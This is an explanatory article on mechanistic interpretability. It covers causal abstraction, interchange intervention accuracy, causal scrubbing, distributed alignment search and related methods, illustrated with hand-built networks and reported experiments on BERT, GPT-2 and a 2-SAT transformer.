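# Do a neural network's internal concepts match the steps it computes?

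## What it means for a network to carry out the steps of an algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long calculation. Some of its numbers, the weights, stay the same for every input, and training finds them by small adjustments that bring the outputs closer to the right ones. Nobody writes down a method for the network to follow, so researchers can look at every number in the calculation and still not understand what method, if any, it follows.

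Researchers propose a reference algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. A reference algorithm is a stepwise procedure in terms that people understand, such as a logic program or a search through a graph. Its intermediate results are its internal variables. In the procedure "check whether the first two objects match, check whether the last two match, then compare the results", one internal variable is whether the first two objects match.

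A network can agree with the reference algorithm on every input while computing something else, just as two pupils can both answer 12 to three times four, one from memory and the other by adding fours. It can also contain information that looks just like one of the algorithm's internal variables without using it. Researchers therefore intervene by changing numbers inside the network and observing the effect, but they have not agreed on how to do this. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, found that most studies relied on ad hoc evaluations and often did not define the basic causal units in their explanations.

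### The parts of a network

A network computes in layers, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. In the simplest design, the feedforward network, each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU(n) = max(0, n), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The results are the layer's activations, one for each of its units, or neurons. Activations change with the input, so they are the place to look for an internal variable.

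Today's language models are transformers. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single symbols, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands long) for each position. Each layer adds something to that vector and passes it on. This running total is called the residual stream.

Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes how much weight to give to the others and adds a weighted average of information from them to the stream. In a model that predicts the next token, a head can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small feedforward network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the vector into a score for each possible output.

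Since all these components add to the same vector, many quantities share the same numbers, and there is little reason to expect one neuron per internal variable. A hypothesis is testable only if it specifies a location. For example, "the network compares the objects" becomes testable when restated as "the result of the first comparison is in the residual stream after layer 3, at the last position."

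### A network whose method is known

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out a network small enough to check by hand. Its task is a version of one that psychologists use to study abstract thought in infants and animals. There are four inputs, x1 to x4, and the correct answer is "true" when (x1 = x2) has the same truth value as (x3 = x4). Two matching pairs give "true", and so do two mismatched pairs. The reference algorithm has two internal variables:

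- B1 = (x1 = x2)
- B2 = (x3 = x4)

Its output C is "true" when B1 and B2 agree.

The network has two hidden layers of four neurons. Take inputs that are 0 or 1. The first hidden layer computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3).

At most one neuron in each pair is active, so h1 + h2 is the distance a = |x1 − x2|, and h3 + h4 is b = |x3 − x4|. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

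y = |a − b| − 0.99(a + b).

An output of at most 0 counts as "true".

| First pair | Second pair | a | b | y | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | true |
| different | equal | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | false |
| equal | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | false |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | true |

The network then puts y through one more ReLU, which turns −1.98 into 0 but doesn't change how any output is read. A reader who looks up the weights may find the last two printed as 0.99, but they must be −0.99, because otherwise two mismatched pairs would give 1.98, which is read as "false".

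If the inputs are only 0 and 1, the term |a − b| would be enough by itself. The other term matters when inputs can take more values, because the difference between mismatched inputs can then vary. With a = 2 and b = 1, |a − b| is 1, which is on the wrong side of the threshold, while the full formula gives −1.97 and the right answer.

### Present, used, and in the right role

The claim that a network computes B1 can mean three things, each stronger than the last: the activations contain information about B1, the output depends on the activations that carry this information, or those activations play B1's role in the algorithm, so that changing them has the same effects as changing B1. Even in this small network, a weaker claim can be true when a stronger one is false.

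A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether some property is present in them. A probe on the first hidden layer could tell without error whether x1 is greater than x2, since h1 is active exactly when it is. But the network does not use this information to compute its output. Neurons h1 and h2 have identical outgoing weights, so replacing (h1, h2) = (1, 0) with (0, 1) changes nothing downstream.

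Researchers test dependence by interfering with the activations. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. For the input (1,0,0,0), setting the second-layer neuron ReLU(a − b) to zero lowers the output from 0.01 to −0.99 and flips the reading to a wrong "true", so the output depends on that neuron. Ablation can also miss a dependence. Zeroing the neuron that carries a changes the underlying numbers but leaves the readings in all four rows of the table the same.

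Ablation can also put a network into a state that no input produces. Activation patching reduces this problem by replacing an activation with the one that another input produces at the same place. Each inserted value is then one the network does produce there, though the combination of values may be new.

Dependence does not establish the third claim. Suppose a researcher concludes from the ablation that the neuron ReLU(a − b) stands for "the first pair differs". The neuron has the value 1 on (1,0,0,0), where the first pair differs. To test the conclusion, the researcher can patch that 1 into a run on (1,1,1,0), where only the second pair differs. If the neuron stood for "the first pair differs", the network would now treat both pairs as different and output "true". Instead it outputs 1.01, which means "false". The neuron affects the output, but it stands for "the first pair differs and the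 second does not", which is not a variable in the algorithm.

Philosophers of mind have proposed similar requirements for saying that an internal state represents a property. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three of them: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can misrepresent the property. The third requirement makes an experiment possible. Suppose one can set the activations thought to encode B1 to "different" while x1 and x2 are equal. If the network then makes the same error that the algorithm would make with a false B1, those activations have B1's role.

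### Swapping one variable at a time

Such an experiment requires describing the algorithm and the network in the same terms, which we can do by treating both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of others. The reference algorithm is a causal model with variables x1 to x4, B1, B2 and C, and the network is one with a variable for each neuron. Intervening on a variable means overriding its mechanism with a fixed value and letting everything downstream run as usual.

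An interchange intervention runs the computation on one input, the base, and takes the fixed value from a second input, the source. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an internal variable, S1, and then adds the third. On the base (1,3,5), S1 is 4 and the output is 9. On the source (4,5,6), S1 is 9 and the output is 15. Replacing the base's S1 with the source's makes the algorithm output 9 + 5 = 14.

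The researcher then makes the matching swap in the network, at the hidden unit that supposedly holds S1. An output of 14 would be informative because neither input produces it on its own. Swapping an irrelevant unit would leave the output at 9, and swapping a unit that already held the whole answer would change it to 15.

In the equality network, B1 naturally corresponds to the pair of neurons h1 and h2. In the source input (1,0,0,0), the first pair differs and (h1, h2) is (1, 0). In the base input (0,0,0,0), both pairs match and the output is "true". Copying the source's two activations into the base gives a = 1 and b = 0, so y = 0.01, which means "false". The same swap in the algorithm makes B1 false and leaves B2 true, so C is also false.

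The base (1,1,1,0) alone gives "false", because only its second pair differs. Swapping in h1 and h2 from the same source makes a = 1 and b = 1, so y = −1.98 and the reading is "true". The algorithm also gives "true", because B1 and B2 are both false and therefore equal. The same change to h1 and h2 turned "true" into "false" on the first base and "false" into "true" on the second, which a neuron that merely pushed the output towards "false" could not do.

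The 16 possible inputs give 256 pairs of base and source for B1 and another 256 for B2. The network matches the algorithm on all of them, because its reading depends only on a and b, and each swap replaces exactly one of these. Researchers call the share of matches interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is 100% here.

A slightly wrong hypothesis about where a variable is stored gives a lower IIA. Suppose someone takes h1 alone to stand for B1 and swaps only that neuron. If the source has an equal first pair and the base has x1 = 0, x2 = 1, then h2 stays active after the swap and the network still treats the pair as different, though the algorithm now treats it as equal. Across all cases, the network and the algorithm agree in 11 out of 16, or 69%. An IIA figure means little without the score for an irrelevant site as a baseline. On this task, swapping a neuron with no effect at all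 would score 50%, since base and source have the same value of B1 half the time.

A low IIA can also reveal that a network with faultless outputs lacks the hypothesised structure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example with two hidden units, which compute 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2 and 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2. The output is their sum minus 1. With inputs of 0 and 1, the output is positive only for (1,1), so the network computes "x1 and x2" perfectly. To test whether the first unit stands for x1 and the second for x2, we can take the first unit's value from (1,0), 0.45, and put it into a run on (0,1), where the second unit's value is 0.5. The algorithm now has two true variables and gives "true", but the network's output is −0.05. This happens because each unit also contains a little of the other input, and the network needs both of these contributions to make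 the output positive. The paper fixes this by training the network on swaps as well as ordinary inputs, after which the same swap gives a positive output.

### When an algorithm is an abstraction of a network

The swaps test for causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on the algorithm's variables and the corresponding interventions on the network have matching effects. Constructive abstraction is the strict version for groups of neurons.

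Write L for the network and H for the algorithm, both as causal models. For each variable X of the algorithm, choose a group of neurons Π_X to stand for it. The groups must not overlap, and some neurons may belong to none. Then choose a map π_X that turns the activations of the group into a value of X. Every value of X must be reachable, but the map may leave some activations without a value. Together these maps yield a translation τ from states of the whole network to states of the whole algorithm, and a translation ω from interventions on groups of neurons to interventions on variables. H is a constructive abstraction of L when

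τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. L_i is the network under the intervention i, and Run gives the values of all variables once the computation has run forward. One can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result, or one can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm. The two routes have to end in the same state.

For the equality network, B1 corresponds to the group {h1, h2}, and its map gives "true" when h1 = h2. B2 corresponds to {h3, h4} with the same kind of map, and C is "true" when y ≤ 0. No variable in the algorithm corresponds to the second hidden layer. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) splits any such simplification into three operations. Here, the operations drop the second hidden layer, merge h1 and h2 into a single variable, and then merge that variable's values, so that (1,0) and (0,1) both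 become "different".

Even in this example, the translation has to leave some activations without a value. No input makes h1 and h2 active together. If a researcher forces both to 1, with the second pair equal, the rule "h1 = h2" translates this as a matching pair, for which the algorithm gives "true". But the network computes a = 2, b = 0 and y = 0.02, which means "false". So the algorithm describes the network only in states that inputs can produce, and the explanation doesn't hold when a researcher pushes activations outside that range.

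Exact agreement on every intervention is more than anyone can expect from a large trained network, and IIA is the graded substitute. In the same symbols,

IIA = E_i [ 1 if the output of τ(Run(L_i)) equals the output of Run(H_ω(i)), otherwise 0 ],

where E_i is the average over interchange interventions that the researcher draws from some chosen distribution. When base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. The choice of distribution therefore matters: a sample full of swaps that leave the variable as it was will produce a flattering number.

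IIA is also weaker than the definition because it compares only outputs. Suppose a rival algorithm stores x1 and x2 unchanged at the first stage and compares them later, and h1 and h2 together stand for the stored pair. Every swap gives the same output in this algorithm as in the network, so IIA is again 100%. Yet the rival is not a constructive abstraction of the network. Inputs with x1 = x2 = 0 and inputs with x1 = x2 = 1 both produce h1 = h2 = 0, so no map can recover the stored pair from the activations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that constructive abstraction fails whenever one activation would need two different translations. A probe would catch the error that the swaps miss here, because it could not read x1 from h1 and h2.

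Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons, so researchers often learn an alignment map, an invertible transformation of the activations, before they form the groups. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat abstraction after such a transformation as a necessary condition for running an algorithm. They do not claim it is sufficient, with good reason, since completely unrestricted maps have been proven to fit practically any algorithm to any network that solves the task.

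### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions test whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a different test in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. It uses a hypothesis about the network to identify swaps of activations that should not affect performance. If h1 and h2 carry only the value of B1, then swapping their activations between any two inputs with the same B1 should leave performance unchanged.

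The procedure works backwards from the output. For each part of the network that supposedly carries an internal variable, it picks at random another input on which that variable has the same value, and takes the part's activations from there. It then does the same for whatever feeds into that part, again with fresh inputs. Parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant get their activations from any input at all. The researcher measures the loss of the scrubbed network, that is, its average error by some measure where lower is better, and reports the share of the original performance that survived:

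recovered loss = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random).

L_model is the loss of the original network. L_random is a baseline, which the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defines as the loss after shuffling the correct labels relative to the network's outputs. A value of 1 means that scrubbing left the loss unchanged, and 0 means that the scrubbed network's loss equals the baseline.

In the equality network, let the loss be the share of wrong answers. L_model is 0, and L_random is 0.5, since half of the 16 inputs have the answer "true". Under the correct hypothesis, scrubbing may replace (1,0) with (0,1) in the first pair of neurons, but this changes no output, so the recovered loss is 100%. Under the mistaken hypothesis that h1 alone carries B1, scrubbing fills h2 with values from random inputs. The network then gives wrong answers in 5/16 of cases, and the recovered loss is (0.3125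 − 0.5)/(0 − 0.5), or 37.5%. The same mistaken hypothesis scored 69% on IIA. The two scores reflect the same error rate, but chance is 0% for recovered loss and 50% for IIA.

When the loss heavily penalizes confident errors, the recovered share can make a poor hypothesis look good. Suppose a classifier for two equally common labels has a loss close to 0 normally and 4 with shuffled labels, because its confident predictions are then often wrong. If scrubbing raises the loss to 1, the formula gives (1 − 4)/(0 − 4), or 75% recovered. A model that ignored its input and gave both labels a probability of one half would have a lower loss, about 0.69. The scrubbed classifier therefore does worse than chance, but only the raw losses show this.

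## Nested equality and sentence inference compared with logic programs

Researchers have to guess which algorithm a trained network follows and where it stores each variable, whereas someone who sets a network's weights by hand knows both. For the first systematic comparisons, researchers took their guesses from logic and linguistics, where people had already written programs that solve the task step by step.

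### A tree of relations in a sentence model

Geiger, Lu and colleagues made one of these comparisons in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The sentences came from MQNLI, a dataset of artificial English built from one template: a quantifier, adjective and noun for the subject, then an optional "does not", an adverb and a verb, then another quantifier, adjective and noun for the object. The quantifiers are "every", "not every", "some" and "no". For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

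The correct labels come from a program based on natural logic, a way of reasoning directly on sentences. The program compares the words in matching positions, then combines the results into relations between larger phrases. For example, "red chair" is narrower than "chair", so "some red chair" entails "some chair", but "no" reverses the direction, so "no chair" entails "no red chair". The program combines adjective and noun relations into a relation between noun phrases, and adverb and verb relations into a relation between verb phrases. It then combines these using the quantifiers and negation. The steps form a tree whose top node gives the label. This tree was the reference algorithm, and each node was a possible internal variable.

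The main network was BERT, a transformer that Google had pretrained on ordinary text. After training on 500,000 MQNLI examples, it got 88.5% of the test examples right. The baseline was an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. It reached 99.4% accuracy on its training data but only 46.3% on the test. The preprint of *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* reports that the training data also included pairs of phrases labelled with the relation that the tree computes for them, and that without these pairs BERT's test accuracy fell to 54.5%. BERT was therefore trained separately on the tree's intermediate steps, but these results don't show whether it used them when it classified whole sentences.

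The researchers looked for each node where it seemed most likely to be. BERT has a vector for every token at each of its 12 layers. For the relation between the object noun phrases, they tried the vectors above the two object adjectives, the two object nouns, and the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the ends of the sentences. They ran interchange interventions at each place. Suppose the base has "some red chair" in the premise and "some chair" in the hypothesis, and the sentences are otherwise identical, so the label is "entailment". If the source's object phrases stand in the opposite relation, with the broader one first, the algorithm's answer after the swap is "neutral". The network should give the same answer when it receives the source's vector.

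They sampled 1,000 examples that the network got right and tried all million ordered pairs. They then looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap, in both directions, produced the algorithm's answer. Such a set is a clique in the graph that links two examples when both swaps between them succeed. At least one swap in the set also had to change the algorithm's answer.

| Tree node | BERT | LSTM |
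|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrase | 38.3% | 0.7% |
| Negation | 21.4% | 0.7% |
| Object adjective | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Subject quantifier | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Verb phrase | 11.4% | 0.4% |
| Subject noun | 5.5% | 1.2% |

BERT's best match was in the fourth layer, above the premise's object adjective, where the algorithm held exactly on 383 of the 1,000 examples. For the LSTM, no node exceeded 2.5%. A probe would not have singled out this location in BERT, because probes could read the noun-phrase relation from nearly every location tested. Only a few of these locations affected the output in the right way.

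The evidence that BERT runs the tree is still weak. Each test used a reduced algorithm with one node as its only internal variable and everything else in a single final step, so no test checked whether one node feeds the next. A set of 383 examples contains over 73,000 pairs, and the rule required an effect on the answer in only one of them. Geiger and colleagues also tried variables that depended on one word more or up to two words fewer than the object noun phrases, and the closest alternatives did nearly as well. Adding the premise's subject noun still gave 37.2%.

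### When a variable is not in any one neuron

The 2021 search could only swap whole vectors. Swapping smaller groups of neurons would be more precise, but it fails when each neuron holds a mixture of variables, as in an example from the previous section. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes "x1 and x2" for inputs of 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons,

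h1 = cos(20°)·x1 − sin(20°)·x2, h2 = sin(20°)·x1 + cos(20°)·x2,

and its output is h1 + h2 − 1.8, where a positive number means "true". Only the input (1,1) gives a positive output, 0.08.

With the base (0,1) and the source (1,1), swapping h1 as if it were x1 gives −0.26, or "false", where the algorithm gives "true". The swap fails because the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees, so x1 and x2 each lie along a direction that combines both neurons. Rotating the hidden vector back gives coordinates y1 and y2 that equal x1 and x2. If we swap y1 and then rotate the vector forward again, we get h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28, and the output is 0.08, or "true", which matches the algorithm.

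Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from examples. It uses an orthogonal matrix R, which turns or reflects a vector without stretching it, so that the transpose Rᵀ undoes it exactly. A swap at a hidden layer then becomes

h_new = Rᵀ( P·R·h_source + (I − P)·R·h_base ),

where P keeps the k coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero, and I leaves the vector unchanged. The loss for one swap is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the algorithm's answer once h_new is in place. Training adjusts only R. The network's own weights stay frozen, unlike in the method from the previous section that trained the network itself to match the algorithm.

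One training step on nested equality, the task of the hand-built network, might use the base (A,A,B,C), where only the first pair matches, and the source (D,E,F,F), where only the second pair does. The correct answer to both is "false". Replacing B1, the result of the first comparison, with its value from the source makes both comparisons false, so the algorithm's answer for the base becomes "true". The computer runs the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer, rotates both vectors with the current R, copies the k coordinates for B1 from source to base, rotates back and finishes the run. If the network gives "true" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61, and gradient descent changes R slightly to reduce it. The experiments averaged the loss over 6,400 examples per step and made at most ten passes through 640,000 examples, so R received no more than about 1,000 updates.

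### Nested equality, layer by layer

The networks had three hidden layers and learned the task from random vectors representing objects. They answered correctly on every test input, including those with objects that were not in the training data. Geiger and colleagues compared three reference algorithms, all of which solve the task. One computes both comparisons, another computes only the first and leaves the rest to the final step, and the third just stores the first object. The table gives the IIA for each algorithm; chance is about 50%.

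| Internal variables | Neurons per layer | Coordinates per variable | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 16 | 8 | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Both comparisons | 32 | 16 | 99% | 67% | 53% |
| First comparison only | 16 | 8 | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| First comparison only | 32 | 16 | 99% | 65% | 50% |
| First object | 16 | 8 | 52% | 53% | 51% |
| First object | 32 | 16 | 49% | 55% | 52% |

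At the first layer, the network matches the algorithm with both comparisons almost perfectly. The figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and come from the same swaps used to train the rotation, but that can't explain a gap between 100% and 52%. Smaller subspaces also worked. In the 16-neuron network, IIA was 88% with one coordinate per variable and 97% with two. At the later layers, the scores drop towards chance. Either the network has already merged the comparisons there, or a rotation is too simple a map to separate them. Nonlinear maps give very different results on this task.

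Without rotations, the best group of adjacent neurons reached only 60% for the two comparisons. The unrotated coordinates closest to the learned rotation reached 73%, so part of the shortfall arose because the search tried only adjacent neurons.

Even with a perfect score, the coordinates for B1 might just store the two objects, with the comparison happening later, a possibility the previous section raised for the hand-built network. To check, the researchers trained a second rotation inside the subspace for the first comparison and looked for the identity of the first object. They got 51%, about chance, so the network had reduced the two objects to "same" or "different".

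The same check gave the opposite result on a second task, MoNLI, in which two sentences differ by one word, as in "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The reference algorithm is a short program that determines whether the first word entails the second and reverses the answer if the sentence contains "not". In a BERT model that solved the task, DAS found both variables in the ninth layer with 100% IIA. But the subspace for the relation between the words split almost perfectly, at 98%, into parts that represented the separate words. The subspace therefore stored the two words rather than the result of comparing them, which the 100% IIA alone did not show.

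### What 64% can mean

Most trained networks score well above chance but well below 100%. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask how to interpret a score of 70%, since the explanation might be mostly right or completely misleading.

An invented network shows why the average can't settle this. It adds three whole numbers x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, and outputs the sum of two internal quantities, S and T. When x is at most 8, S = x + y and T = z. When x is 9 or 10, S = 0 and T = x + y + z. The output is correct for all 1,000 inputs. The hypothesis is that S holds the internal variable x + y.

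| Base | Source | Share of pairs | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 8 | x ≤ 8 | 64% | all |
| x ≤ 8 | x ≥ 9 | 16% | none |
| x ≥ 9 | x ≤ 8 | 16% | none |
| x ≥ 9 | x ≥ 9 | 4% | only if x + y is the same in both |

With the base (9,1,1) and the source (10,5,1), for instance, the algorithm gives 15 + 1 = 16 after the swap, while the network still gives 11. The total IIA is 64%, against about 7% for a site with no effect. The algorithm is exactly right for 80% of the inputs and plays no part in the others. A different network could get the same 64% with the algorithm only approximately right, because S holds a noisy version of x + y on every input. There would then be no large group of inputs on which the algorithm holds.

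The 2021 clique measure would distinguish these two networks, since it would find the 800 inputs in the first and only a small set in the second. Its weakness is that a single failed swap is enough to exclude an input.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues relax this rule and let several algorithms share the inputs. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, X, Y and Z, and used DAS to look for the separate numbers, the sum of each pair and the full sum. The three numbers could be swapped separately up to the fourth layer, but by the eleventh only the full sum could be swapped. In the layers between, all the partial hypotheses had middling scores. X + Y scored higher than the other pairs, probably because GPT-2 has access to X but not Z when it processes Y.

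Their method assigns each input to one of the candidate algorithms. For every candidate, it builds a graph of the inputs in which the line between two inputs has weight 1 if swaps succeed in both directions and 0.5 if they succeed in only one. It then forms a group by adding inputs, best connected first, as long as the average weight stays above a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest group to its candidate and repeats the process with the remaining inputs. Inputs that fit no candidate go to a trivial algorithm whose only internal variable is the final answer, so it is always right but explains nothing. The strength of the explanation is the share of inputs assigned to nontrivial algorithms.

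The gain was clearest on a second task, in which GPT-2 worked out 64 logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". In the tenth layer, no single algorithm covered more than about half of the inputs if every swap had to succeed, but a combination of two covered 88%. One stores whether the first input has a "not" in front of it, and the other has already applied the outer "not" to the first input, as De Morgan's laws allow.

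The 88% figure needs careful interpretation because storing an operator unchanged counts as an explanation here, though it is hardly a step in a computation. The method also forms its groups from the same swaps it reports on, so perfect agreement within a group is guaranteed and only the group's size is a finding. It doesn't count swaps between groups.

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use groups of inputs to find out what is wrong with a hypothesis. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, find a candidate location and draw the graph of successful swaps. Then they search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are joined. To guard against groups that are accidents of the sample, they train a classifier to predict which group an unseen input belongs to.

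Their test case was a GPT-2 model that computes (o1 and o2) or o3, where o1, o2 and o3 each compare two tokens. They started with the crude hypothesis that a certain site in the seventh layer held the final answer, and got an IIA of about 78%. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "o1 and o2" was true. Swaps worked within each group but often failed between them.

We would expect this pattern if the site held only o3. When "o1 and o2" is false, the answer equals o3, so the site appears to hold the answer. When "o1 and o2" is true, the answer is always "true", so every swap within that group succeeds. Half of the swaps between the two groups should fail. If each comparison is true half the time, independently of the others, 10/16 of all pairs lie within a group and 6/16 lie between groups. The expected IIA is then 10/16 + 3/16, or 81%, which is close to the 78% they measured.

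The split suggested "o1 and o2" as a missing variable, and DAS found a nearly perfect site for it. Repeating the procedure at an earlier, weaker site for "o1 and o2" split the inputs by o1. Li and colleagues conclude that the network computes (o1 and o2) or o3 rather than the equivalent (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3). The nearly perfect site supports this, though searching for "o1 or o3" and "o2 or o3" as well would have compared the two formulas more directly.

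The method also worked on a language model not trained for the task. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered who had filled a given container. The hypothesis was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were joined in the graph, but the large group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. For questions about the middle statements, the model must rely on something else, which this experiment did not identify.

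### Swaps that ought to change something

A group can also have perfect agreement without the site representing the concept. Li and colleagues looked for the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B and got an IIA of 14.3% overall, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping London for Chicago shouldn't change the language, so a site unrelated to language would pass that test too. The grouping shows that the site fails whenever the language should change.

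*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) scores swaps that change the variable separately from swaps that leave it alone. Its main aim, however, is to speed up the search for a location. DAS needs a location before it can learn a rotation, and trying every layer and every subspace size is slow. PLOT compares all locations at once by their effects on the output.

For nested equality, they trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons and drew 1,000 pairs of base and source. For each of the two comparisons, they recorded how the algorithm's output changes when that variable comes from the source. For each of the 48 neurons, they recorded how the network's output changes when that neuron alone does. Every variable and every neuron now has a list of 2,000 numbers, its effect signature. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material at the lowest total cost, matches the two collections.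 It chooses weights Π_ij that minimise

Σ Π_ij · ‖u_i − v_j‖²,

where u_i is the signature of variable i and v_j that of neuron j. Each variable has the same total weight to give away and each neuron can take only its share, so the two variables can't both put all their weight on the same neuron. A further term smooths the weights to make the calculation fast.

PLOT uses the weights only to shortlist neurons. It then tests, on a separate set of pairs, how many of the top neurons to swap for each variable and how strongly to push them towards their source values. In one run it selected six neurons for the first comparison and five for the second. Across ten runs, PLOT's average IIA was 99.3%, compared with 99.7% for DAS. PLOT's average was above 99% both for swaps that should change the variable and for swaps that should not. PLOT took about 4 seconds, and DAS took 184.

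So a handful of ordinary neurons did nearly as well as a learned rotation on a task where the 2023 search over neurons had reached only 60%. The networks differed, and the new one used only 100 fixed objects instead of new random vectors. But PLOT could also combine neurons from anywhere in the network and adjust the strength of the swap, while the older search tried only blocks of neighbouring neurons. The low score in 2023 was therefore weak evidence that no small set of neurons would work.

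Rotations mattered more in a recurrent network that adds 4-bit numbers. For the carry digits, PLOT reached 79% with the original neurons and 94% with principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. DAS reached 99%, and did so in less than a third of the time when PLOT chose the location first.

The largest test used Gemma-2-2B on multiple-choice questions, with the position of the right answer and its letter as the internal variables. Full DAS averaged 89.6% and took over eight hours, while PLOT followed by DAS averaged 87.5% and took 25 minutes. Full DAS still left about 8% of swaps unexplained for the position and 13% for the letter. We cannot tell from these averages alone whether the failures are spread over all questions or come from a group that the model answers in some other way.

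## A transformer that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied

A network can reach a perfect IIA while its intermediate results differ from the algorithm's, as in the MoNLI experiment. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the intermediate results directly. They applied their method to a known network for clock arithmetic and to a small transformer they trained on 2-SAT, a logic problem that several quite different algorithms solve correctly.

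### Two ways to solve 2-SAT

A 2-SAT formula is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Each condition, called a clause, joins two literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. Take

(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x2) and (not x2 or x3).

Whatever x1 is, the first two clauses together require x2 to be true, and the last clause then requires x3 to be true. Setting all three variables to true satisfies the formula. Adding the clause (not x2 or not x3) would also require x3 to be false, making the formula unsatisfiable.

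The fast way to solve 2-SAT follows chains like this one. The clause "a or b" means that if a is false then b must be true, and if b is false then a must be true, so every clause gives two if-then rules. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, the rules lead from "true" to "false" and also from "false" to "true". In the longer formula, if x2 is false then x1 is true, so x2 is true. But if x2 is true then x3 is true, so x2 is false.

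The slow way is to try every assignment. With five variables there are 32 assignments, and with ten there are 1,024. Both methods always give the right answer.

### The algorithm in the trained model

The model has two blocks, each an attention layer followed by an MLP. It reads a formula of ten clauses with up to five variables and classifies it as satisfiable or unsatisfiable with 99.76% accuracy.

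Palumbo and colleagues concluded that the transformer tries assignments. The first block parses the sequence of tokens into a representation of the formula's ten clauses. In the second block, 34 hidden neurons of the MLP test whether particular assignments make all the clauses true. The rest of the network answers "satisfiable" if at least one of these neurons is active.

A transformer can test many assignments at once because neurons in the same layer work in parallel, and in principle, one ReLU neuron is enough to test each assignment. If m is the number of clauses that a given assignment makes false, then ReLU(1 − m) is 1 when the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 when it does not. For the assignment "all true", m is 0 on the three-clause formula above and 1 on the longer one, so the neuron would be active on the first formula and inactive on the second. The trained neurons do not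 follow this pattern as neatly, and describing exactly when each one is active was the hardest part of the analysis.

### Translating between activations and symbols

Comparing intermediate results requires a way to translate a list of activations into something like "the third clause is (x1 or not x4)". Palumbo and colleagues took their framework from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing computer programs without running them on every input. For example, an analyser may keep only the sign of each number. This is enough to determine that the product of a positive and a negative number is negative, whatever their values. Such an analysis needs a function α from concrete values to abstract descriptions and a function γ from descriptions back to concrete values.

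In the transformer, the concrete values are activations and the descriptions are the internal variables of the reference algorithm. After the first block, α turns the activations into ten clauses, and γ turns ten clauses into activations that the second block can take as input. At the hidden neurons, α turns each of the 34 activations into "true" or "false", and γ turns each truth value back into a number.

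Translating with α and then back with γ usually loses detail. In the equality network of the first section, α could map both (1,0) and (0,1) to "different", and γ could map "different" to (1,0), so (0,1) would come back as (1,0). This loss is harmless in that network, but in a trained network one has to check whether the lost details matter.

### The four axioms

Divide the network N into components N_1 to N_n, and the algorithm A into matching steps A_1 to A_n. Write N_1:i for the first i components run one after another, a prefix of the network, and A_1:i for the same prefix of the algorithm. Let x be an input and z = N_1:i−1(x) the activations that reach component i. The input's own translation is α_0(x). Palumbo and colleagues require four conditions, each of which must hold with a probability of at least 1 − ε over randomly drawn inputs:

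- Component equivalence: α_i(N_i(z)) = A_i(α_i−1(z))
- Prefix equivalence: α_i(N_1:i(x)) = A_1:i(α_0(x))
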